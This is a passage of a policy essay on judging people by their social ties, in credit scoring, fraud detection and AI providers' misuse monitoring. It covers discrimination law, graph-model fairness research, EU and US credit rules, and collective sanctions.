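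The Center for Responsible Lending, a consumer group, argued in *CRL Comments On "Report to the Congress"* that the survey had missed much of the practice. The survey counted a customer only if the issuer had sent a letter naming the practice as a reason for the cut. These letters give at most four main reasons, so where a customer shopped would not appear if it ranked fifth. The survey also left out customers who would otherwise have been offered a higher limit or a lower rate, and it may have missed models that issuers bought from other companies.

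These are good objections, and they mean 320,000 is better read as a minimum. The Center for Responsible Lending also estimated that more than half of American households might have a card from an issuer influenced by where they shop or what they buy. That is an estimate of how many people the practice could reach, and it is little help in judging how many it hurt. The group's remaining complaint was that nobody had properly examined the effect on minority and low-income customers. The Federal Reserve had already said it couldn't do this, partly because credit discrimination law stops issuers from recording their customers' race.

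An AI provider's records would probably undercount the people affected by their ties in the same way. A log of bans and the reasons for them would omit requesters who, because of a tie, got more cautious answers from the model without being told or waited an extra month for vetted access. To count everyone affected, the provider would have to rerun past decisions without considering ties and see which ones changed.

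By the time of the survey, only three of the six issuers still used such information, and one of those used it only occasionally. Issuers said in interviews that bad publicity had deterred them from adopting these practices. According to the Center for Responsible Lending, the media's examples included customers marked as high risk for paying for marriage counselling. A couple who heard about this might have put off getting help, or paid in cash. Issuers also use the same purchase records to spot stolen cards, and the Federal Reserve warned Congress against restricting that use. When a purchase looks strange, the issuer can phone the cardholder, who can usually confirm or deny it in a minute.

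### Agreeing to answer for others

Some lenders openly make borrowers responsible for one another. In a joint-liability loan, common in small-scale lending in poorer countries, members of a group promise to cover each other's debts. Suppose five market traders each borrow $100. If one can't repay, the other four must each pay $25 more, or the whole group loses the right to borrow again.

The traders have good reason to choose partners carefully, monitor them and help one who is struggling, and they are well placed to do so because they know one another's businesses better than the lender does. Freedman and Jin suggest that Prosper's groups likely did so much worse than expected because members had no such obligations and nobody could verify their ties. The exception was a friend who bid on the loan and so took on part of the risk.

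Joint liability still isolates the riskiest borrowers, because traders who must cover each other's debts will avoid them, just as people do in Wei and colleagues' model. Members may also have little choice about making the promise if a group loan is the only one on offer. But they know what they are answering for, and they get a loan in return. People scored by their friends' records have made no such agreement, often don't know that the score exists, and may not know what their friends owe.

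An AI provider could adopt the agreement instead of the score. A vetted security researcher might sponsor a newcomer and agree that the provider would review the sponsor's own access if the newcomer misused the service. The sponsorship would be evidence in the newcomer's favour for the same reason that a friend's bid is on Prosper. The friend of the user banned over the hospital plot never sponsored anyone, and may first hear of the plot when the provider refuses their request for a network scanner.

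## Discrimination through a person's ties

That refusal would be more troubling if refusals like it mainly affected people of one religion or ethnic group. This could easily happen even if the provider doesn't record either trait, because people tend to know others like themselves. A monitor that scores requesters by their ties may therefore end up scoring them by religion or ethnicity.

### Traits, proxies and associates

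Suppose the requester met the banned friend through a mosque, and the monitor raises the requester's estimated risk. Whether this is discrimination, and what kind, depends on why the monitor raised the estimate.

If the monitor raises the estimate because the requester is Muslim, that is *disparate treatment*, which means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race or religion. European law calls it direct discrimination. If the requester is not Muslim but the monitor raises the estimate because the friend is, that is *discrimination by association*, which means treating someone worse because of another person's protected trait.

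The monitor might instead give weight to membership in a chat group whose members nearly all attend the mosque. Membership is then a *proxy*, a neutral-looking feature that stands in for a protected trait. If a developer chose the feature to single out Muslims, this is still disparate treatment. If the model learned to use it in training and nobody noticed, the more likely complaint is *disparate impact* (indirect discrimination in European law), in which a neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. A rule that raises the risk rating of anyone with a banned contact could also have a disparate impact if Muslims have more banned contacts than other people.

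People easily confuse discrimination by association with guilt by association, but the first concerns a friend's traits and the second a friend's conduct. A monitor that flags a requester as suspicious only because a friend plotted against a hospital may be relying on very poor evidence, but it is not discriminating by association.

American law mostly protects people as members of groups such as races and religions. In *The Networked Nature of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2014), danah boyd, Karen Levy and Alice Marwick argue that these categories are incomplete because an algorithm may sort people by whom they know. People can then be treated unequally because of their position in a network, whether or not it matches a protected trait. For example, the colleagues of a wrongly banned security tester may all get worse service because of that tie, which no statute names.

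This argument would be hard to turn into a legal rule. Every use of ties treats people differently because of their position in a network, even when a provider uses a shared payment card to catch a banned user who has come back. Lawmakers would have to decide which positions to protect, and it isn't obvious that knowing someone the provider banned should be one of them.

### Equal conduct, unequal exposure

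An invented example shows how judging people by their ties can produce a disparate impact when two groups behave identically. Each group has 10,000 members, of whom 4 per cent misuse the service. The provider watches the first group more closely, so it flags 2 per cent of that group and 1 per cent of the second, all of them misusers. Each person has ten ties, eight of them inside their own group, and people choose their contacts without regard to misuse.

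In the first group, the chance that a person has no flagged tie is 0.98⁸ × 0.99², or 83.4 per cent, so 16.6 per cent have at least one. In the second group, the chance is 0.99⁸ × 0.98², or 88.6 per cent, so 11.4 per cent have at least one. The difference depends on what share of people's ties are within their own group.

| Ties inside own group | First group with a flagged tie | Second group with a flagged tie |
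|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 of 10 | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| 8 of 10 | 16.6% | 11.4% |
| 10 of 10 | 18.3% | 9.6% |

Suppose reviewers read the conversations of every unflagged person with a flagged tie, and recognise every misuser they see. They find about 33 more misusers in the first group and 34 in the second, but they also read the conversations of about 1,600 innocent people in the first group and 1,100 in the second. Reviewers read the extra 500 people's conversations because the provider watched their contacts more, not because they behaved differently.

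Deleting group membership from the monitor's data would change none of this, because the monitor never used it. A provider that knew people's groups could at least notice that about 2 per cent of its reviews in the first group find misuse, compared with 3 per cent in the second. This suggests that it is too readily reviewing people in the first group because of their ties.

### Do graph models widen the gap?

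Graph neural networks might be expected to widen such gaps because they combine each person's data with data from the people they are tied to. *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a protected trait can influence these models' predictions through those ties even when developers leave the trait out of the inputs.

To measure how much ties contribute, researchers have to test models on the same people with and without their ties. Qian, Mao and colleagues (2024) did this in *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets*, comparing an ordinary neural network, which ignores ties, with a graph network, which uses them. Two of their data sets come from Pokec, a Slovak social network, where the models predicted users' field of work and the groups were regions. The third covers basketball players, where the models predicted salary and the groups were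 based on nationality. In the table, the first figure in each pair is without ties and the second is with them. Gaps are in percentage points.

| Data set | Accuracy | Gap in positive predictions | Gap in recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pokec-z | 65.2 → 69.4 | 2.8 → 4.8 | 1.9 → 5.1 |
| Pokec-n | 67.4 → 70.2 | 6.6 → 7.8 | 8.7 → 11.6 |
| NBA | 67.3 → 72.0 | 4.0 → 2.0 | 0.8 → 3.3 |

Ties made the predictions more accurate every time, and they also widened the gap in recall every time. Among the basketball players, though, the gap in positive predictions halved, so whether the ties made matters worse depends on which gap one cares about. (There were only 403 players, so neither result is very secure.)

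The gap in positive predictions grew much more on three other popular data sets. On one, which covers credit card customers, it went from 2.3 to 11.5 points. But researchers created the ties in these sets by linking people whose records looked alike, so the ties contain little new information. On the credit card data, the graph network was also less accurate. Results like these are weak evidence about real friendships, as are those of later studies that use the same data.

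Newer work focuses on closing the gaps. In *FairProp*, Kariotakis and Konar (2026) reduced a standard graph model's gaps in positive predictions on the two Pokec sets from 5.2 and 6.6 points to 0.7 and 0.2 points, and accuracy fell by only 0.4 points on each set. Each time the model mixes in the neighbours' numbers, their method then shifts everyone's numbers so that all groups have the same average. They show in a simplified case that making this correction only once, at the end, can make the smaller group bear almost all of the lost accuracy.

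A small gap between groups can also be a bad sign. Ye, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *FairGSE* that some corrected models had closed the gap by giving nearly everyone the same label. On the credit card data, one model's false positive rate was close to 100 per cent. A monitor that flagged every requester would have no gap but would be useless, so a provider has to look at the errors in each group as well as the difference between them.

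Those errors can differ greatly between groups. *Relational Graph Modeling for Credit Default Prediction* (2026) reports false positive rates of 52 per cent for one age group and 21 per cent for another. In a pretrained version of the model, the rates were 71 and 13 per cent. The borrowers' own records may account for much of the gap, so it isn't evidence that their ties caused it.

The research closest to misuse monitoring is on detecting anomalies such as fake accounts and fraudulent payments. *Enhancing Fairness in Autoencoders for Node-Level Graph Anomaly Detection* (2025) warns that these detectors can represent minority groups poorly and so be less accurate for them, but notes that researchers have only recently begun to study fairness in this area. An AI provider therefore has to measure whether its own monitor widens gaps between groups.

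Measuring discrimination requires knowing who belongs to which group. *Fairness-Aware Graph Representation Learning with Limited Demographic Information* (2025) cites findings that fewer than 30 per cent of users volunteer such information. *Grad2Fair* (2026) describes a method that tries to infer groups from the signals a model produces during training instead. On the Pokec-z dataset, the groups' signals overlap so much that the method first exaggerates the model's bias to tell the groups apart. A provider that inferred its users' ethnicity this way, even to protect them, would create a sensitive record of information many of them had chosen not to give.

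### Associates in American credit law

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds that include race, religion, national origin, sex and age. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau implements the act through Regulation B. The *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* includes among the prohibited grounds the traits of "individuals with whom an applicant is affiliated or with whom the applicant associates". A lender may not turn people down because they do business with members of a certain religion, or because of the race of people living near a house they offer as collateral.

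This wording is still in the version that took effect on 21 July 2026, but the Bureau removed disparate-impact liability from the regulation the same day. That removal matters more for anyone scored through a network.

The rule on associates covers their traits but not their debts. A lender breaks it by marking an applicant down because her contacts are Catholic, but apparently not by marking her down because they pay their bills late, even if nearly all of them belong to one ethnic group. Under the old regulation, she could have challenged the second practice using the effects test. Under that test, a practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be illegal unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well in a less harmful way.

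*CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the consumer law group NCLC, sets out the new wording. Neutral criteria now break the rules only if they function as proxies for protected traits and the lender designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of those traits. The rule seems not to cover a graph model that learns a proxy nobody intended. It may also discourage lenders from checking for proxies, since a lender that finds one and keeps using it is easier to accuse of intent than one that never checked.

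Under the commentary, a credit-scoring system that meets the regulation's statistical standards may use age as a variable, but no other protected trait. Kariotakis and Konar's correction adjusts each person's numbers according to that person's group, so an American lender probably couldn't use it to reduce a racial gap.

### The argument over disparate impact

In CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the Bureau bases its case mainly on the text of the act. In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and gave central importance to a phrase about making housing "otherwise" unavailable, which refers to the effect of an action. The credit act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" certain traits and has no similar phrase. The old regulation relied on congressional committee reports, which the Bureau considers too weak to make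 up for the missing phrase. The Bureau also worries that fear of liability leads lenders to think about race when they design policies, or to avoid new policies that would widen access to credit.

NCLC replies that the Supreme Court used the phrase "on the basis of" in 1971, in the employment case that established disparate impact, three years before Congress passed the credit act. Regulators and courts read the act as allowing disparate-impact claims for about fifty years, and Congress amended it several times without objecting. Other critics pointed out that the 2015 decision also allowed claims under a section of the Fair Housing Act that has no wording about effects. The Bureau answers that this section contains an exemption that would be pointless unless disparate-impact claims were possible, and that the credit act has no such exemption.

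The Bureau's reading of the text is defensible, but it doesn't resolve the critics' practical objection. Many of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal came from opponents, and some argued that intent is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. The Bureau responded to policy objections by saying that policy cannot override the law. If it is right about the law, the act covers little of the discrimination that a model learns from its data without anyone choosing it.

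Courts will decide whether the Bureau is right, and they need not defer to it, as Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to overturn the rule. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced a second suit on 29 October, by the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the second suit as widening an ongoing legal battle.

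Other laws still allow disparate-impact claims. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, home equity loans and home improvement loans. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate-impact regulation, but NCLC argues that the claims would survive because the statute itself allows them. For credit cards and car loans, applicants have to rely on state law. Greenberg Traurig lists New York and Illinois among the states that allow such claims. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders of the state's law on the day the Bureau published its rule.

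A New Yorker who is denied a credit card because of her contacts' debts may have a legal claim that an applicant in another state lacks, even if the same bank scored both with the same model.

### A disabled son and an electricity meter

The Court of Justice of the European Union has ruled on discrimination through ties in two leading cases. In *Coleman v Attridge Law* (2008), Sharon Coleman, a legal secretary in London, was the main carer for her disabled son. She said her employer treated her worse than parents of non-disabled children and called her lazy when she asked for time off to look after him. The Court held that if she was right, this was direct discrimination because of disability, even though she was not disabled herself.

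*CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015) involved a much looser tie. The electricity company CHEZ put meters about 1.7 metres above the ground in most places. In a mainly Roma district of the town of Dupnitsa, it put them six or seven metres up, saying that people there had tampered with meters and made illegal connections. Anelia Nikolova ran a shop in the district and couldn't read her meter. She was not Roma, and nobody had shown that she had tampered with anything.

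The Court held that she could still rely on the European ban on ethnic discrimination, because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours. It left the Bulgarian court to decide whether the discrimination was direct or indirect. If it was indirect, the company could defend the practice as a way to prevent fraud and protect the network, but only if no less restrictive measure would work and the harm to residents was not excessive. The Court was troubled that the company had treated every household in the district alike, regardless of who had tampered with the meters, and that this treatment was offensive and stigmatising.

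Nikolova's case involves both kinds of association. The company held her neighbours' conduct against her, which is guilt by association, and it apparently did so in that district because of who lived there.

### Living close to one's parents

Using a person's ties can also be discriminatory when they are only used to decide whom to check. Dutch students who live away from home can get a larger grant than those who live with their parents, and some claim it dishonestly. From 2012 to 2023, DUO, the agency that pays the grants, used a risk profile to help choose which students to investigate, sometimes by visiting their homes. Students got more points if they were younger, were in vocational education or had an address close to their parents'.

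The last of these is a reasonable clue, because someone who claims to rent a room two streets from their parents may well still live with them. But students with a migration background were more likely to live near their parents and to be in vocational education, so inspectors using the profile visited them more often, although it contained nothing about ethnicity. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2024 that the selection was discriminatory and unlawful. The government apologised and set aside about €61 million to repay more than 10,000 people.

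The Dutch case is a warning to AI providers not to assume that sending a conversation to a reviewer is harmless because the reviewer can dismiss the flag. A group that faces more checks will have more of its offences found, and strangers will look into the private lives of more of its innocent members.

### Which rules could reach an AI monitor

The rule in the CHEZ case is the most likely of these to apply. It comes from the EU's Race Equality Directive, which covers goods and services available to the public, and a chatbot that anyone can subscribe to appears to be such a service. Suppose several accounts behind one crowded internet address have run scams, and the provider tightens its checks on everyone who uses that address, most of whom are Roma. A shopkeeper who uses the address and can no longer get help with a network scanner could make much the same argument as Nikolova.

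The provider would have a legitimate aim, but it would also have to show that it needed to use the address. The incremental gain from using the address therefore matters legally as well as technically. If judging each account by its own conduct would catch nearly as many scammers, the provider will find it hard to argue that a less restrictive method wouldn't be enough.

The directive covers race and ethnic origin but not religion, and it excludes differences of treatment based on nationality. The members of the mosque's chat group would therefore need to rely on national law or show that the monitor had singled them out by ethnic origin. The rule in *Coleman* applies to employment, so it could matter if an employer disciplined someone because of a provider's risk score, but it doesn't govern how a provider treats its own customers.

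In the United States, the Fair Housing Act doesn't apply to an ordinary AI subscription. An older civil rights statute protects the right to make contracts regardless of race, so it could apply to a provider that refuses customers. But NCLC notes that claims under it require proof of intentional discrimination, so it is little help when a model has learned a proxy for race by itself.

Regulation B could apply to AI customers who pay after they use the service. The commentary defines credit as any right to defer payment of a debt, for business as well as personal purposes. A company that uses a model all month and then pays an invoice is arguably receiving credit. A provider that withdrew this arrangement because of the religion of the company's business partners could therefore be breaking the rule on associates. The regulation doesn't protect customers who pay in advance, because they receive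 no credit.

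## Which ties the law lets lenders and fraud teams use

Discrimination law protects people who are treated worse because of a trait such as ethnicity. It doesn't protect someone marked down because of her friends if people in every group are marked down just as much for theirs. Some lending rules do protect her, because they forbid lenders to use certain ties against any applicant and let rejected applicants find out what the lender relied on. Fraud investigators work under much looser rules, so it matters whether an AI monitor is more like a lender or a fraud investigator.

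### Friends on social media

ITU's *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy* notes that lenders may judge applicants by the attributes of their social network, and that a patent Facebook secured in 2015 covered this among other things. In the patent's example, a lender rejects an application if the average credit rating of the applicant's friends is below a set minimum.

The EU has ruled out using social network data to assess borrowers for most consumer loans. Article 18 of *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* requires a lender to check that a consumer is likely to repay, using relevant and accurate information about "income and expenses and other financial and economic circumstances". It adds that "Social networks shall not be considered as an external source". Article 19 closes an obvious way around this by forbidding lenders to process social network data they find in a credit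 database. The rules have applied since 20 November 2026.

The recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of the European Union's directive, give only a short reason. They refer to data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should use no more personal data than it needs, and say that lenders should not use information from social networks to assess creditworthiness. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which advises the EU's institutions on privacy, gave a fuller argument in its *Opinion 11/2021 on the Proposal for a Directive on consumer credits* (2021). It argued that data used to assess a borrower should have a clear relationship with the ability to repay, and should not affect the borrower's privacy in a disproportionate or unexpected way. It also worried that lenders would collect too much if the law let them decide what was relevant.

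Lenders had replied that new kinds of data help people with little credit history. The EDPS quoted the European Commission, which thought it unclear how accurate the new methods were or what they added to older ones, and noted that lenders often aimed them at vulnerable consumers. The phone study described earlier partly supports those doubts, since the contacts' late payments added nothing once the model included the customer's own calling habits. But the exclusion also stops lenders from using social network data even if they count it only in an applicant's favour, as the study recommended for call data. As a result, someone with little credit history may be refused a loan.

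The exclusion had little force in the Commission's first draft. MLex's *Instagram-lending ban is EU's first attempt to curb Big Tech finance moves* pointed out that it appeared only in a recital, which is part of the law's text but not binding. The final directive moved it into the articles.

### What the wording leaves open

Article 18 does not define "social network". The draft referred to "social media platforms", so the term probably means services like Facebook rather than any group of people who know one another. If so, it would not cover a phone company's record of who called whom.

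The word "external" causes another problem. Lenders may use both internal and external sources, so a social media company that started lending could argue that its users' friendships were internal data. The recitals count against this argument because their exclusion of information obtained from social networks isn't limited to external sources, but the binding text is less clear.

The EDPS also asked for a ban on using people's searches and browsing history, but the final article doesn't mention either. As the EDPS wanted, it does exclude all the special categories of data that EU privacy law protects, such as health, religion and ethnic origin.

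These gaps matter less if courts apply the rest of Article 18 strictly. Arroyo Amayuelas (2024), in *A Third Directive on Consumer Credit*, reads it as allowing only financial and economic data about income and spending, related to the type, length and amount of the loan. On that reading, a lender wanting to use phone records or a list of friends would have to show that a friend's unpaid bill is information about the applicant's own finances, which it usually isn't.

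The directive lets lenders consider other people who have a financial connection to the applicant. If two people apply together, the lender assesses what they can repay jointly. The lender should also account for the living expenses of the applicant's household, and may consider a guarantee. An applicant can therefore benefit from a brother's promise to cover the debt, but not from his record of paying his own bills on time.

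These rules cover only consumer credit. Loans above €100,000 are mostly outside the directive, as are mortgages and loans to businesses, so a bank may still score a firm by its trading partners, as in the Korean study. Article 18 also deals only with creditworthiness, so it doesn't regulate a lender that looks at a social media profile to check whether an applicant is using a stolen identity.

### A rule that has not reached everyone

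A directive requires governments to change their own laws, and a consumer generally can't enforce it directly against a private lender. Governments had until 20 November 2025 to make the changes. Law Society Gazette's *EU unveils latest infringement package* (2026) reports that by the end of January 2026 the Commission had opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 member states for failing to notify it of complete legislation.

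On 1 October the Commission sent a second warning to the 16 countries that still had not done so. Jornal Económico's *Bruxelas dá dois meses a Portugal e outros 15 membros para transpôr* (2026) lists them: Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovenia and Spain. They had two months to respond, after which the Commission could take them to the Court of Justice and ask for fines. Some of the 16 may have passed part of what the directive requires, so being on the list doesn't mean that a country lets lenders freely use social networks.

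The new rules took effect on time in Germany, according to Tageblatt's *Neue Richtlinie bei Kreditvergabe* (2026), and in Finland, according to Demokraatti's *Velaksi ostaminen muuttui nyt* (2026). Spain missed the deadline, according to Qué!'s *Ley de crédito al consumo* (2026). Italy has passed a decree, but the decree allows an adaptation period that may depend on further rules from the Bank of Italy, according to Radar Digital's *BNPL in the EU*. A Finnish applicant can therefore rely on the new protection today, while a Spanish applicant may have to use general privacy law instead.

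### Neighbours, relatives and joint accounts in Britain

British regulators dealt with a cruder version of the same problem more than thirty years ago. When someone applied for credit, credit reference agencies searched their files by address as well as by name. The lender could see the unpaid debts of anyone recorded at the applicant's home, including a lodger or a previous occupant the applicant had never met.

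The Data Protection Registrar, who enforced the privacy law of the time, ordered the agencies to stop, and they appealed to the Data Protection Tribunal. In 1991, ruling on cases brought by Infolink, CCN, Equifax and others, the Tribunal accepted that other people's records helped lenders predict who would default, but held that the practice was unfair. The law required agencies to process personal data fairly, and the Tribunal gave most weight to the interests of applicants, who could be refused a loan because of a stranger's debts.

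The Tribunal therefore treated accuracy and fairness as separate questions. An agency could not win by showing that its predictions got worse without the neighbours' debts. But the Tribunal softened the Registrar's orders. Agencies could keep using records of people who appeared to live with the applicant as family, so a lender could still refuse a woman a loan because of her adult son's debts.

The industry gave up most of that exception in the mid-2000s. Today a British credit file links two people only if they have a *financial association*, such as a joint account, a joint mortgage or a joint application for credit. Being married or sharing a flat doesn't create an association by itself. Once two people are linked, a lender considering an application from one may also look at the other's record.

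The usual reason for keeping this tie is that each holder of a joint account can be liable for the whole overdraft. If one of them stops paying, the other may have to repay the debt, whereas an applicant isn't liable for a neighbour's debts. The lender can therefore use the tie to estimate what the applicant may have to pay, much as it can use a customer's bankruptcy to estimate a supplier's losses.

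An association can outlast the relationship, because closing the joint account does not remove it automatically. Either person can ask the three main credit reference agencies (Experian, Equifax and TransUnion) for a disassociation. Each agency keeps its own file and will normally break the link if the two no longer share any finances. But someone who has escaped an abusive partner and still has a mortgage with him generally stays linked to him, and his missed payments can go on harming her credit applications.

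The British rule is easier to apply than a test of how well each tie predicts. An applicant can understand the rule, check whether the link on her file is correct and take steps to end that link. But a requester whose phone number is in a banned friend's address book may not know that the link exists.

### Telling people why

A ban on using a tie does little for applicants who can't tell whether the lender obeyed it. The duty to give reasons matters even more in the United States, where no general rule bars lenders from using social networks in credit decisions.

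An American lender that turns someone down must normally send them an *adverse-action notice* within 30 days. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the lender must give its main reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. The reasons must be specific, so the lender can't just write that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or scored too low. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report, so that the applicant can get a free copy and dispute mistakes.

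The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued two circulars on how lenders must explain credit decisions made with complicated models. In 2022 it said that a lender could not avoid giving reasons because its algorithm was too complex to explain. In 2023 it added that a lender could not just tick the closest reason on a standard form if the real reason was different. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped would probably have to say more than "purchasing history".

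The Bureau can easily withdraw guidance like this, and it withdrew 67 guidance documents at once in May 2025. If it withdrew both circulars, lenders would still have to give specific reasons, because the act and Regulation B require them. But lenders would no longer have a clear warning that this duty has no exception for models they don't understand.

Notices have a drawback when the reason they give is a tie. A borrower who learns that late payments hurt her score can start paying on time. But if she learns that her friends' debts hurt it, her quickest remedy is to drop those friends, as in the model of strategic friendship described earlier. Disclosure would encourage the behaviour that makes this kind of scoring harmful, so it is better to forbid lenders to use friendships than to make them disclose that they do.

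### When a score is a decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, such as decisions necessary for a contract, but the person can then usually ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

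In December 2023, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but said the factors and their weights were a trade secret. The Court rejected the argument that credit agencies only supply the score and the bank decides. Otherwise nobody would owe her an explanation, since the bank didn't know how the agency had reached the score and the agency said it had made no decision.

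The same reasoning could apply to an AI provider's suppliers. Suppose a security company sells risk scores for email addresses, and an AI provider automatically refuses any new customer with a bad score. If the refusal affects the customer seriously enough, the security company could be the one making the decision, even though it never deals with the customer.

In February 2025 the Court ruled on the case of an Austrian phone company that had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. It held that the customer must receive an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on their data. A mathematical formula would not meet this requirement. Showing how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, for example by telling an applicant that she would have passed if she had not missed two phone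 bills.

If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data, it has to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. This conflict is more likely when a decision uses ties, because a provider couldn't fully explain why a friend's ban counted against a requester without revealing that the friend was banned, and perhaps why. The provider could say that a contact's record mattered without naming the contact, but a requester with few contacts could easily guess who it was.

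The credit directive goes further than Article 22 in one respect. Arroyo Amayuelas points out that its right to an explanation applies whenever the assessment uses automated processing, so it seems to apply even if a bank employee makes the final choice. The applicant can ask for a clear account of the assessment and its logic, and for a review. According to the recitals, the explanation should include the main variables. If a database search led to the refusal, the lender must also disclose the database, the search result and the categories of data it considered.

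She argues that a review should leave out any data the lender was not allowed to use. Applicants who discover that their contacts counted against them should therefore get a new assessment without that data. They may still be refused a loan because their own income is too low. She also thinks it is unclear how far companies can use trade secrets to justify withholding information, a question that the Dun & Bradstreet ruling has since partly answered.

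### More freedom for fraud teams

The EU's AI Act treats credit scoring as a high-risk use of AI, which brings duties on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. People affected by a high-risk system's decision can also ask for an explanation of the part it played. The Act makes an exception for systems used to detect financial fraud, so these duties and the right to an explanation don't apply to them. A bank that uses the same network of customers for credit scoring and fraud detection therefore has to meet the high-risk duties only for the credit score.

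Under the act, these high-risk duties were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

Other laws make similar allowances. The GDPR's recitals describe preventing fraud as a legitimate interest and list monitoring for fraud and tax evasion among the purposes for which national law may authorise automated decisions. Under the credit directive, a contract may let a lender stop a customer drawing on a credit line if the lender suspects fraudulent use. In the United States, a shop's refusal of a card at the till usually doesn't count as an adverse action, so it requires no notice. American banks must report suspicious transactions to the government and may not tell the customer they have done so.

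Fraud teams must still follow the GDPR, including Article 22 if nobody reviews a serious decision. They are also subject to the AI Act's ban on social scoring, which has applied since 2 February 2025 and covers private companies as well as governments. The Act prohibits using AI to score people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, out of proportion to what the person did, or in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from.

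The Commission's guidelines on the ban give the example of a welfare agency that estimates the risk of fraud from things with no apparent connection to it, such as the nationality of a claimant's spouse or the claimant's behaviour on social media. Such a system would be unlawful, even though its purpose is to catch fraud.

### Why treat fraud differently?

The best of the usual reasons for hiding a signal is that fraudsters would work around it. A fraudster who learns that he was caught through a shared device will buy another one. This supports hiding the signal, but not the fact that a decision was made. The argument is also weaker for ties that people can't easily change, since they can do little with the information except correct it.

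Urgency is a good reason to act before checking. A bank has a second or two to stop a payment on a stolen card, while a loan application can usually wait a day. Once the bank has blocked the payment, it has time to phone the cardholder, so the initial urgency doesn't justify locking an innocent person out for a month without an explanation.

Fraud teams also face adversaries who lie about themselves. A lender can check an ordinary borrower's real history, but a thief applying in someone else's name will have that person's excellent record, so the lender learns little from the record and may learn a lot from the device. This is a strong argument for using same-actor ties but a much weaker one for using friendships, because a friend's fraud doesn't show that the requester's own record is false.

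The argument from adversaries can also be taken too far, because a wrong accusation of fraud may do more harm than a refused loan. In Britain, companies share records of suspected fraudsters through Cifas, a fraud prevention organisation. A record can last for six years and make it hard to open a bank account. Cifas therefore expects its members to have evidence clear enough to take to the police before they add someone. Members can investigate a suspicious tie with much less evidence, but a tie alone would rarely justify a record.

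### Is an AI monitor a fraud team or a lender?

An AI monitor does both kinds of work. Checking whether a banned user has opened a new account is comparable to fraud detection, because the monitor is looking for a fact about the past that someone may be trying to hide. There are good reasons to keep its signals secret and to act quickly, and a person flagged by mistake can often clear it up by proving who they are.

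When an AI provider raises a requester's estimated risk because of a friend, it is making a forecast about someone whose identity nobody doubts, as a lender does. Some secrecy is still reasonable, because attackers would like to know how the forecast works. A request for working attack code may need an answer within seconds, but a decision to admit someone to a programme for vetted security researchers can take a week. That gives the provider time to ask about the requester's own work, as a lender asks for payslips.

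The law mostly doesn't specify which ties AI providers may use. The credit directive and the AI Act's high-risk rules for credit scoring don't apply to a monitor that screens a chatbot's customers, because it doesn't assess their creditworthiness. The provider therefore doesn't need the exception for fraud.

Article 22 of the GDPR could apply if a monitor banned a freelance programmer who needed her account to earn a living and nobody reviewed the ban. It is less likely to apply if a person properly examines each ban, as OpenAI says its staff do, or if the monitor only makes the model more cautious. A requester who gets slightly worse answers because of a friend may therefore have no right to an explanation under Article 22, but she can still ask the provider for a copy of the personal data it holds about her.

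The ban on social scoring could also apply. If a provider collected phone numbers to help people find their friends, then used them to restrict the friends of banned users, a regulator might ask whether it was using the data in an unrelated setting. The provider would answer that both uses belong to one service and that it had warned users about its misuse prevention. The second condition would be harder for the provider to meet, because the requester in the scanner example has done nothing, so any restriction based only on the friendship could be disproportionate.

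A provider could adopt the British test without waiting for a regulator. Under that test, a joint account counts as a tie because if one holder defaults, the other can owe the debt. By similar reasoning, a colleague's stolen password counts because the intruder may also get into the requester's account, and so does a manager's power to order an employee to carry out an attack. The friend's ban over the hospital plot does not count unless the provider has evidence that the friend can use the requester's account or has drawn the requester into the plan.

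## Penalising a whole group for one member's conduct

Suppose the requester works for the same company as the user banned over the hospital plot, and the provider suspends all 200 accounts in the company's workspace. The provider doesn't think the other 199 people were involved in the plot, but they lose the service because of what a colleague did.

Penalising a whole group for one member's conduct is a collective sanction. It may be unfair to the innocent members, but the people who impose it don't have to believe that those members are guilty. A teacher who keeps a class in after someone throws a chair knows that most of the children didn't throw it. Football authorities who close a stand because some fans in it chanted racist abuse know that they are also shutting out fans who stayed silent.

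A collective sanction differs from an association inference in whether proof of a member's innocence should change the outcome. If the provider restricted her because it thought she was probably involved, the proof should end the restriction. But it doesn't affect a suspension of the whole company meant to make the company behave better, because that decision didn't depend on suspecting her.

### When a group penalty can be justified

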